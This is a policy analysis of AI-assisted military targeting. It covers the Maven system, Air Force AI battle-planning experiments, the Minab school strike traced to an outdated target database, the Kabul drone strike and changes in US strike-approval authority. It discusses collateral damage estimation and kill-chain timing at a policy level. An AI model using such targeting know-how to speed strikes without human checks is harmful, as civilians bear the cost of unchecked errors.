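No system of this kind yet runs the whole American cycle, so these savings are forecasts. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco regard the software as the easier part and data about America's own forces as the main obstacle. In their example, a target requires four long-range cruise missiles of a type that only specially qualified crews may use. A squadron has two F-35s that can carry two missiles each, and two pilots are free. Unless the pilots' qualifications are in the system, someone has to ask the squadron, and a schedule that took minutes to compute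 has to wait for the answer.

A squadron may keep data on its stocks, repairs and pilots' qualifications in a local spreadsheet and think of it as administrative paperwork. Units are often reluctant to share such files because outsiders might misread them or find errors. A Pentagon review identified the problem about 20 years ago, and in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth again ordered the services to open up their data. Since the review, the military has made good progress in sharing intelligence and the positions of its units, but little in sharing data on stocks, repairs and qualifications. A headquarters may therefore have more recent data on an enemy launcher than on its own pilots.

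Maven lets Army artillery batteries fire sooner, so they also run out of ammunition sooner. Their stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and staff arrange resupply by voice, email and chat. There are small signs of change. DefenseScoop reports that an intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division has built tools in Maven that gather data on its own people and equipment.

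### The Air Force's planning experiments

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco doubt that software can reliably choose weapons and plan individual missions. The US Air Force has been testing similar software in Las Vegas since April 2025, in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams get about two weeks to build a tool for one part of battle management, the job of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Military crews work on invented problems with and without the tool. The Air Force said that AI made planning seven times as fast in the first experiment, with no more mistakes than people made.

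In DASH-2, held in August 2025, seven teams built tools to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute. Not all of the software's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, and an officer needs more expertise to catch a subtle error than an absurd one.

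*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) gives the official account, which is more favorable. It reports that the software was as accurate as people, though one tool's recommendations were valid only 70% of the time. A single change to that tool's algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours per problem, and at 70% validity about 90 of the 300 would be invalid. In practice, the software would have to rank the solutions, and the officer would see only the top few.

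At DASH-3 in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel and software tools produced full courses of action, which are plans that include routes, timing, fuel and supporting aircraft. The personnel took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were usable. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were usable. Henley also describes the software as "up to 90% faster", which would mean it took nearly two minutes, so the time saving is approximate.

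The result is impressive, but 97% is the best tool's score, not the group's. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave other reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems under stress, including some outside air operations. Both sides worked from about 20 pages of briefing documents and unclassified stand-ins for real data. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance beforehand, and there is seldom time for that when facing an enemy. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and in the Air Force's model, drawing up courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

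Since then the Air Force has linked several steps together. In May 2026 an experiment called MASH combined tools from different companies to work out what could be done about a target, match weapons to it and draw up courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier. With the software, the team completed five or six in that time. It had also gained a week's practice, which may explain part of the improvement, and analysts were still analyzing the data.

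| Experiment | People alone | With AI | Share of plans usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, August 2025 | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 70% for one tool |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | People 48%, best tool 97% |
| MASH, May 2026 | 1 task in 50–60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | Analysis under way |

Another DASH followed in July 2026, with rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes it as a success but gives no times and doesn't say what share of the plans were usable.

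The experiments show that software can draft plans much faster than people, and sometimes better. Saving 18 minutes matters little in a 24-hour sequence, but it could be decisive against a launcher that will drive away in half an hour.

### The case for speed

Mobile targets are the most obvious reason to want faster analysis. General Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Without software, a shortage like this often means that nobody examines an image, or that someone examines it only after a mobile launcher has left.

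Commanders also want to protect their own people, and a launcher destroyed before it fires cannot kill anyone at an American base. CENTCOM said that it gave priority in Iran to places that posed an imminent threat, and one of the Post's sources said that Maven and Claude had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. Protecting American forces is a strong reason to attack a loaded launcher quickly. It is a much weaker reason to hurry attacks on the 1,450 industrial targets in the White House count, since a factory cannot move, though bombing it early may prevent some later production.

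Another argument is about competition. Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, a retired deputy head of US Army Futures Command, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want machines to replace human decisions. Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, accepts AI that supports the kill chain but not AI that controls it. That distinction becomes harder to apply in practice when people can examine only a small share of what the software produces.

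Faster planning should also free staff and give commanders more time. Air operations centres are short of people, and a planner who no longer has to reconcile spreadsheets can study how a mission might go wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest that a headquarters could use the time saved either to react sooner or to review more options. They warn that leaders may underestimate how much time and how many people hard judgements need, and that a reduced staff would cope badly if the system failed. Cutting staff would also leave fewer people to review options.

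Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, thinks armed forces are using these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In late November 2026, nearly nine months and more than 13,000 targets after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. This does not prove that speed was useless, because more Americans might have died in a slower campaign.

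## Deciding whether the intelligence can be trusted

A commander who gets a target file in minutes still has to decide whether to believe it. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war in Iran, an American strike on the southern city of Minab hit a primary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The missile appears to have hit the building planners had selected, but their description of it was more than ten years out of date.

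### What makes a target file trustworthy

If a target file describes a building as a naval barracks, the commander first needs to know where that description came from. An analyst may have watched sailors going in and out, or copied the word from an earlier file. The age of the evidence matters too, because a description can go out of date while the coordinates stay correct, as when a barracks becomes a clinic. Extra sources help only if they could be wrong independently, so three reports that repeat one informant count as one source.

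Analysts should state how confident they are, and why. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis, distinguishes likelihood from confidence. An analyst may think a building is very likely a barracks but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one old photograph. A commander who hears only "very likely" won't know there is a reason to ask for newer imagery.

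Someone also has to look for contrary evidence by asking what they would expect to find if the description of the site were wrong. If a barracks had become a school, there might be a playground, a new wall, a separate entrance and an entry in an online directory, all of which existed at Minab.

A summary's fluency does not show whether its sources are current, checked or independent. A language model can write equally smooth sentences from a photograph taken this morning and from a database entry that nobody has checked since 2015. If ten reports copy one mistaken entry, the summary may present them as ten reports in agreement. Software can attach a date and a link to every statement, but this helps only if someone opens the links, and the links will not reveal an error if the document that would correct it is in a different system.

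If image-recognition software labels a building "barracks, 99%", the confidence score reflects how well the picture fits what the software learned from its training images. At best, 99 out of 100 such labels are right about the picture. The score doesn't reflect changes since the picture was taken. If, hypothetically, 2% of such buildings changed use each year, about 13% would have changed after seven years, and the chance that a label was still right would be about 86%. The software would still show 99% for every building.

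### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree") school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once been part of the base. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the building became a school more than a decade before the war, after a fence went up between it and the base. Colourful murals lined the schoolyard, and Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* notes that an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers on the base, and others came from local families. The school taught boys and girls in separate rooms, though news reports often call it a girls' school.

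In May, Admiral Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, described the site as an active cruise missile base, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters. The base may therefore have been a lawful target, but that would not make a school beside it a lawful target.

On the morning of the strike, school staff heard at about 9.40 that bombs were falling on Tehran and began telephoning parents to collect their children. State media announced at 10.15 that all schools were closing. One father took his ten-year-old son home and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was coming. Soon afterwards he heard the explosions. Iranian authorities put the first strikes in the area at about 10.45.

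Between 170 and 264 pupils were in the school at the time, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which has no crew to notice children in a yard. At least six other munitions hit the naval compound, and it is still unclear how many hit the school.

Counts of the dead vary. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) breaks down the local prosecutor's final count as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, spent months confirming names from open sources. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, includes a higher figure from Iranian state media.

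| Who counted | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor (Crust News) | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars (Associated Press) | 157 to 168 | 123 of the 157 people named |
| Iranian state media soon after the strike (Associated Press) | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian officials (Stewart and Zengerle) | More than 175 | Not given |
| Iranian state media (Cohen) | 182 | 168 |

The first two counts are probably the most reliable, because both identify the victims in some detail and they nearly agree. The highest count may have come from mistaking the early total of 168 for the number of children.

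### How the school stayed on the target list

In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the building had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. These details come from a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. An American official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school but the staff who developed targets did not know.

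The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs, is at the centre of the target system. It dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in data. Its planned replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), would automate much of that work, but it is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing faults in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the target database. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old, so the problem is older than the use of AI in targeting and extends well beyond Iran.

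Old photographs explain only part of the error. The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the target was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, but by then the building had been a school for years and the playground was visible from above. Staff also reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. They may have checked that it was still standing and undamaged without checking again what it was used for.

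The strongest evidence of a missed opportunity comes from Cohen's sources. They said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date, and approved strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of them said the commanders did this for "expediency", as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform on which staff develop targets. If this is right, the system flagged the weakness in the file and the commanders chose to proceed. However, the sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has released no documents that would confirm their account.

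Target vetting is meant to catch this kind of error, but American doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not publicly known whether it asked for vetting.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that reviewers normally check each target once more in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they notice something odd, they send it for analysis by computer vision software, which can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. The weakness of this arrangement is that the software best suited to finding small changes is used only after a person has noticed one.

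Having more than 1,000 targets on the opening day made careful review harder, but the school was on a list that staff had compiled beforehand. If checking the current use of a building took two hours, checking 1,000 buildings would take 2,000 hours. Fifty analysts could finish in five eight-hour days, and the American build-up in the region lasted 30 days. A shortage of analysts or a late demand for more targets is therefore a better explanation than a lack of time on 28 February. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

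The Pentagon had also lost many of the staff who look for civilians near targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office Congress had ordered in 2022. Wes Bryant, who had led a branch of the office, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals.

With its full staff, the office might have found the school, so the cuts removed a chance to correct the mistake. But the mistake was much older than the cuts. Bryant also said that people in the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date when he worked there, and the analyst's note had gone unnoticed for about three years before Congress ordered the office's creation.

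### The unpublished investigation

By 11 March, a preliminary inquiry had found that the United States carried out the strike, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). A general from outside CENTCOM then took over the investigation and in April submitted a report, which CENTCOM kept for further examination. In June, senators drafted a measure to restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget to obtain details of the strike (Bloomberg Government, *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike*, 2026). O'Connor notes that the Pentagon had still not released its report by 26 November, more than three weeks after the midterm elections.

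In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the elections. Crust News, a partisan outlet relaying the story, says the investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI. Without the report's text, outsiders can't tell how much weight the investigators gave each factor.

The military has also left out a routine check of its own. Battle damage assessment after a notable strike normally has three phases. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the intended target and what damage it did, and staff completed both within a week. In the third, analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this phase by early July, and that CENTCOM had restricted the investigation's interviews to a handful of officers. Commanders still choosing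 targets in Iran therefore could not learn from the interviews. But a US official told Cohen that the independent investigation replaced the third phase and that the two could not run together.

Cohen's sources connected the omission to an earlier third-phase assessment, in 2025, which found that American strikes had not destroyed Iran's nuclear programme, contrary to President Trump's claim. The finding angered the White House and Hegseth, and the DIA's director later lost his job. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, analysts who remember it may be slower to volunteer evidence that a strike went wrong.

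Outside bodies have reached legal conclusions without the report. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that in September a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in the conflict. According to Crust News, the mission also found that the Minab school was clearly identifiable and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department did not consider the mission's report credible.

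### The dispute over the cause

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gathered intelligence and built the target lists. They say the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the Guard compound was a fixed site on a list that CENTCOM had compiled over decades. They think AI might have prevented the strike, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

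The database was wrong before Maven existed, which supports the first part of this argument. The second part, that AI would have caught the error, depends on what data the software would have used. A system that compared new images with old ones could well have detected the walls and the playground. A system that summarised the official file would have repeated that the building belonged to the navy. A person with a web browser could also have found the school, so the second part is partly an argument that somebody should have looked.

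Others put more emphasis on speed. Steven Feldstein told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, and that a design flaw can cause outsized problems because software now combines so much of that intelligence. A commentary on the legal site Völkerrechtsblog presents Minab as evidence that choosing targets with AI at such speed is risky. Albergotti shares some of this concern, and asks whether reviewers can keep up with the number of targets that AI now compiles.

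These explanations are compatible. The false entry came from people and an old database, and haste may be why nobody corrected it. "Overreliance on AI" could describe different mistakes. Planners may have accepted Maven's ranking of the site without opening the site's file, or they may have opened it and assumed that the software had already checked whether it was current. The first mistake would call for a rule that somebody must read each file, and the second for a clear display of what the software has and has not checked.

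Public evidence shows that an American missile hit the school and that the target data was out of date. There is also good reason to believe that an earlier note and later warnings failed to stop the attack. The evidence does not show whether Maven or Claude proposed the site, how long anyone spent on the file, or whether the school would have escaped attack in a slower campaign. Maven's logs and the investigators' interviews might be enough to answer the first two questions. The third would remain a judgement, because commanders with more time might still have ignored the warnings.

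Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, before Project Maven began, and ten civilians in 2021. Her argument focuses on the institution that had the warnings and the power to act on them, and it holds whichever account of the software is right.

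Figures for Maven's accuracy add little to the argument about Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its rate falls below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These are Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they describe an older version of the software. They measure how well it recognises objects in images. Some errors are missed tanks, and later checks may catch others, so the figures do not mean that 40% of attacks hit the wrong target. At Minab, planners took the building from an existing list, and software could have correctly recognised it as a building without identifying it as a school.

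A study of harm on the ground would be more useful than a recognition score. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, found that civilian harm rose after the American military introduced AI targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, because President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, and the number of strikes also grew. But the result weakens the claim that better software will protect civilians whatever rules commanders apply.

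### Eight hours of video in Kabul

More time and fresher images would not necessarily have been enough either. On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation from Kabul, a drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in the courtyard of a house, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The military believed that the driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing a suicide attack for the Islamic State.

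Drone crews had followed the car for about eight hours. Intelligence reports had warned of an attacker in a white Corolla, so the staff took Ahmadi's ordinary errands as signs of an attack. When he loaded containers of water, they thought he was loading explosives. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, later blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. His review found that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though the child was easy to miss at the time.

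In both Kabul and Minab, the staff had a description of the target and did not test it hard enough against other explanations, though the evidence was minutes old in Kabul and years old at Minab. If one team watches eight hours of video with the same suspicion throughout, the last hour adds little to the first. Said recommended putting someone beside the strike team to question its assumptions, and ten minutes with such a person might have been more useful than another hour of surveillance.

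The Pentagon also admitted the Kabul error and gave details in less than a month. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up these errors if it only copies how staff already work. He thinks the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

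### Automated cross-checks

Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag any conflict for a person to examine. Public sources can reveal errors that internal reviewers all miss because they rely on the same military data. Minab is a nearly ideal case for this check, because the school appeared in public listings that the official database did not use.

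Such a check could also save reviewers a lot of time. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and the software flags 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 correct ones. Reviewing only the 135 flagged files, at 30 minutes each, would take 67.5 hours, compared with 500 hours for the whole list. But ten wrong targets would remain among the 865 unflagged files, and a commander in a hurry might treat those files as safe. Reviewers might also learn to dismiss the flags, since about 70% of them would be false alarms.

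Public maps have gaps too. A village school may not appear on any of them, so the lack of a listing is poor evidence that a building is military. A government could also register its bases as schools. One false listing would only require the attacker to do an extra review, since a flagged building can still be attacked, but thousands could overwhelm the reviewers. A fresh satellite image would help with both problems, though it may not show what goes on inside a building.

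The bigger obstacle is that the targeting platform reportedly had warnings already, and commanders bypassed them. They could bypass another warning too. A stronger design would keep a fixed target off the approved list until someone had added recent evidence of its use, and would require any officer who overrode the block to record a reason under their own name. The delay would matter little for most buildings, such as barracks, because they don't move. For a mobile launcher, the same rule could mean losing the target. A public map would reveal little about the launcher anyway, although it could still show a school across the road.

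Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so they don't get them. That may be changing. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported in November that the company behind Maven now emphasises civilian protection. The Pentagon could test any such tool on the target list as it stood on 27 February, using only information available on that date. The test would show whether the tool flags the school, how many other sites it flags, and how many of those are errors.

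## Who may authorise the use of force, and how long it takes

Even when staff trust a target file, they need approval from someone with the right authority before they can attack. How long this takes depends largely on how far up the proposal has to go. An officer in the same room can answer in minutes, whereas proposals that needed the American president's approval have waited for months.

### From a target file to an approval

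*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which intelligence has located a senior enemy commander, responsible for scores of coalition deaths, in a compound in a crowded district. Staff have positively identified the commander and next need a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm an attack would do to civilians and their property.

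American staff work through up to five levels of estimate. They check whether homes or protected sites lie within reach of the blast, then try smaller bombs, other fuses and other angles of attack until no civilian building is in danger. If they can't achieve that, they estimate casualties by multiplying the number of people likely to be in the area at that hour by the share of the area affected, and by the share of people there whom the weapon would probably kill or injure. If 40 people sleep in a block of flats, the bomb would affect half of it, and half of the people in that part would be killed or injured, the estimate is ten casualties at night. If only 12 people are home at noon, the estimate falls to three, so who has to approve the attack can depend on its timing.

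Software can do this arithmetic in seconds. The weak point is the number of people, which often comes from a table of averages for that type of building. The method also leaves out passers-by nobody knows about and explosions from ammunition stored inside.

A legal adviser then considers whether the attack would be lawful, and staff check it against the rules of engagement. In American practice, according to Just Security, a combatant command usually sets out these rules in detail first. The rules list the forces that troops may treat as hostile, restrict certain weapons and include a procedure for commanders to request more authority. If the attack falls within every limit, the officer holding target engagement authority can approve it. Otherwise, the officer must change the plan, drop it or refer it to a higher authority.

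British doctrine adds a policy adviser, who answers "should we?", to the legal adviser, who answers "could we?" Killing the commander in the compound might be lawful and still anger a third party whose support a peace settlement needs, split the coalition, or lead residents to stop supplying intelligence. Summers points out that no fixed rule resolves such a question. An AI-DSS can collect facts for both advisers, but the policy adviser's answer depends on what the government wants from the war, which can change overnight. Software trained on last month's approvals might recommend the strike even when the government no longer wants it, such as on the morning of a ceasefire.

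### What sends a decision upward

Expected civilian harm is the most explicit trigger for referring a strike to a higher authority. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any air strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. The limit may have already led planners to discard their worst proposals, or the referrals may have added delay without stopping any strikes.

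The location of a strike affects who must approve it, partly because a crowded street raises the estimate of civilian harm and partly because of politics. A strike in a country where the attacker is not openly at war can damage relations with that country's government, and a local commander is badly placed to judge that risk. The target's identity can also raise the level of approval required. NATO's sample table reserves approval of attacks on political leaders for its most senior commander, and American rules require a separate Justice Department analysis before a strike against a US citizen.

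US Africa Command separates deliberate strikes, which go through several layers of review, from defensive strikes, which protect American or partner forces in immediate danger. A combatant command can usually authorise defensive strikes without White House approval, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. This gives a commander who is short of time a reason to call a strike defensive, so the label is worth checking afterwards.

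In December 2025 the Pentagon gave commanders on the ground discretion to act against drones over American bases, another threat that leaves little time to respond. A single policy, described in the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, replaced about ten overlapping memoranda. An officer who had to work out which memorandum applied might have lost the few minutes in which the drone was in range.

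### How long presidential approval took

President Barack Obama is often said to have taken an average of 58 days to approve a strike. The figure comes from a leaked secret Pentagon study of operations in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, which The Intercept published as *Small Footprint Operations 2/13* (2015). The study's average was about 79 days, and it falls to 58 only without the longest case, which took 274. The median was 35.5 days, and the fastest approval took 27, as Klein (2015) notes in *A Response to the “Drone Papers”*.

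All of these figures are based on ten approvals. Of the 24 proposals submitted, officials had approved ten, refused four and were still considering ten, which had already waited 196 days on average. Leaving out the unfinished cases makes the process look quicker than it was, and the study team estimated that including them would double or triple the times.

The president's approval also covered more than a single strike. The Intercept's *Small Footprint Operations 5/13* (2015), a shorter version of the study, describes two steps. Intelligence staff first condensed the case against a person onto a "baseball card", which went up through the regional command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defence secretary and the National Security Council's committees to the president. His approval gave the task force 60 days to act. Before each strike, the task force then needed a low estimate of civilian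 harm and near certainty that the target was present, based on two forms of intelligence with nothing contradicting them. The regional command, the American embassy and the host government also had to agree, and an objection from any of them stopped the strike.

Klein takes the documents to mean that the president approved each individual operation. The Intercept's *The Kill Chain* concludes that Obama approved each target but not each strike, which fits the two steps better. The 79 days therefore mostly passed before anyone had a drone over the target, and they made up a small part of the whole:

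| Stage | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the intelligence on a person | 4.8 years | 6.0 years |
| Approval up to the president | 1.2 months | 2.6 months |
| Finding the person again and attacking | 7.2 months | 8.3 months |

Approval took about 3% of the average total time. Of the 14 people on the approved list on 1 January 2012, 11 were still on it when the study ended. Faster approval would have done little to speed up those cases, because the task force had too few drones, long flights to its targets and trouble confirming people's identities.

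Problems with authorisation could still make the task force miss an opportunity to strike. In June 2011 a strike in Somalia on a man code-named Peckham failed because of an aircraft malfunction, a problem in the naval command, and confusion or delay over who could approve it. American forces killed him seven months later.

A former special operations officer told The Intercept that analysts had to rebuild the case from the beginning when the 60-day authorisation expired, which could tempt a team to shoot before the deadline. Finding and attacking an approved person took a median of 7.2 months, so a typical case would have needed at least three renewals.

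Klein finds the slow process reassuring because senior officials examined each case and sometimes refused. Four refusals in 14 decisions suggest that the review was more than a formality, but it did not prevent civilian deaths. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 55 civilians among at least 293 people killed by American attacks in Yemen in those two years, though the CIA, which had its own list and rules, probably carried out some of the attacks.

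### Moving authority instead of buying software

In the invented 24-hour example, faster analysis cut time-to-decision from 18 hours to 8.2. If the commander instead delegated approval to an officer in the operations room, and authorisation took 30 minutes rather than six hours, time-to-decision would fall to 12.5 hours with no new software. Both changes together would cut it to about 2.7 hours, so delegation would remove two-thirds of the time left after speeding up the analysis.

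If the same case had to wait the median 35.5 days for the president, faster analysis would shorten the time to a decision by about 1%. If the president approved the target in advance, there would be no wait for approval on the day of the attack. Changing who decides, and when, can therefore save much more time than making analysis 60 times faster.

Delegation also changes what the decision-maker knows, and it saves time partly because people ask fewer questions. An officer near the fighting may have a better view of the street, but probably has fewer lawyers at hand and no policy adviser.

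### American rules from 2013 to 2025

Four administrations have moved the authority to approve strikes outside declared war zones up and down the chain of command, without needing new sensors or faster computers. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) made the British distinction between "could" and "should" part of written policy: after lawyers had found a target lawful, officials had to decide separately whether attacking it was wise. The president approved operational plans, and disputes among senior officials went to him. Once a plan was in force, agencies needed no further presidential approval to strike an approved high-value target unless US citizens were involved, according to NDTV's *Newly Declassified Document Sheds Light on How President Approves Drone Strikes*.

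President Trump's first administration replaced these rules with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Agencies now proposed "operating principles", which could cover a persistent campaign. They had to state the campaign's expected tempo and who could approve each type of operation. The president still had to approve action against a group that no earlier proposal covered, and in some other cases that are redacted in the published version. Within those limits, a commander could attack without sending names to the White House.

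The ACLU's *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill* relays reports that the standard of proof for the target's presence also changed, from near certainty to "reasonable certainty". For strikes in some countries, officials accepted reasonable certainty that civilian men would not be harmed, but still required near certainty for women and children. A lower standard also saves time, because a crew can stop watching sooner.

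President Biden suspended the 2017 rules on his first day in office and signed new ones in October 2022. The new rules covered every country except Iraq and Syria (Kokotakis, 2023). Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, the president approved named individuals as targets, as well as a plan for each country. But an approval now lasted until the next annual review, which reduced the pressure of the old 60-day limit. In an emergency, agencies could ask the president for a faster decision. They had to send a first report within 48 hours of an operation.

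In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that again moved authority down the chain of command. Commanders can now order air strikes without case-by-case approval from Washington, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* described the change as partly a response to complaints that White House involvement had slowed attacks on time-sensitive targets. Another official told CBS News that the new process could weaken armed groups faster but would raise the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

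| Period | Who approved | Certainty that the target is present | Certainty that no civilians will be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 practice | President for each target, several officials for each strike | Near certainty | Low estimated harm |
| 2013 rules | President for plans, agencies for most strikes within them | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| 2017 rules | President for new groups and some other cases, otherwise as delegated | Reportedly reasonable certainty | Near certainty, reportedly lower for men in some countries |
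| 2022 rules | President for country plans and named individuals | Near certainty | Near certainty |
| 2025 directive | Commanders, without case-by-case approval | Not public | Not public |

The government has released no approval times for the later periods to compare with the 79 days, so how much time was saved is unknown. Part of the earlier wait may also have come from a president's reluctance, which a change of procedure would remove only by taking the decision away from the president. The 2025 change came as the administration dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Hegseth said he wanted no "roadblocks" to the president's orders. If legal advisers become more hesitant to object, approvals may get faster without a change in the written rules.

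### Delegation in the battle of Mosul

The battle to retake the Iraqi city of Mosul from the Islamic State in 2016 and 2017 shows how hard it is to measure the effects of delegation. At first, many coalition air strikes needed approval from strike cells, small headquarters in Baghdad and Erbil where staff watched the fighting by video. In December 2016 Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, the American commander of the coalition, issued a directive that let officers advising Iraqi units nearer the front approve more strikes themselves. He maintained that the rules of engagement had not changed. Even if they had not, the directive could have made a large difference because it changed who applied them.

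Iraqi commanders had complained about slow air support, and officers on both sides described a quicker response after the directive. These accounts make the gain in speed credible, but they do not give average times before and after the change.

On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a house in the al-Jadida district, aiming at two snipers. More than 100 civilians sheltering there died. CENTCOM's investigators found that neither the coalition nor the Iraqi troops knew the civilians were there, and that bad weather had interrupted drone surveillance for the previous two days. They also concluded that explosives placed by the Islamic State had brought the house down, though some survivors disputed this. A collateral damage estimate leaves out secondary explosions of that kind, among other effects.

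A general in Baghdad with the same file might well have approved the same bomb, since he would not have known about the families inside either. A slower process could have helped if someone had used the time to ask residents or wait for clear skies. A rule requiring higher approval for every strike on an occupied district when surveillance had lapsed would have addressed this problem more directly than a general rule about rank.

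The Associated Press later estimated that between 9,000 and 11,000 civilians were killed in the battle, and attributed about 3,200 of the deaths to coalition or Iraqi bombardment. Civilian harm rose in early 2017, after the directive, but that was also when the fighting reached the dense western half of the city, where the Islamic State kept residents from leaving. The timing alone therefore cannot show how much of the increase, if any, was due to delegation.

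### What the law requires when time is short

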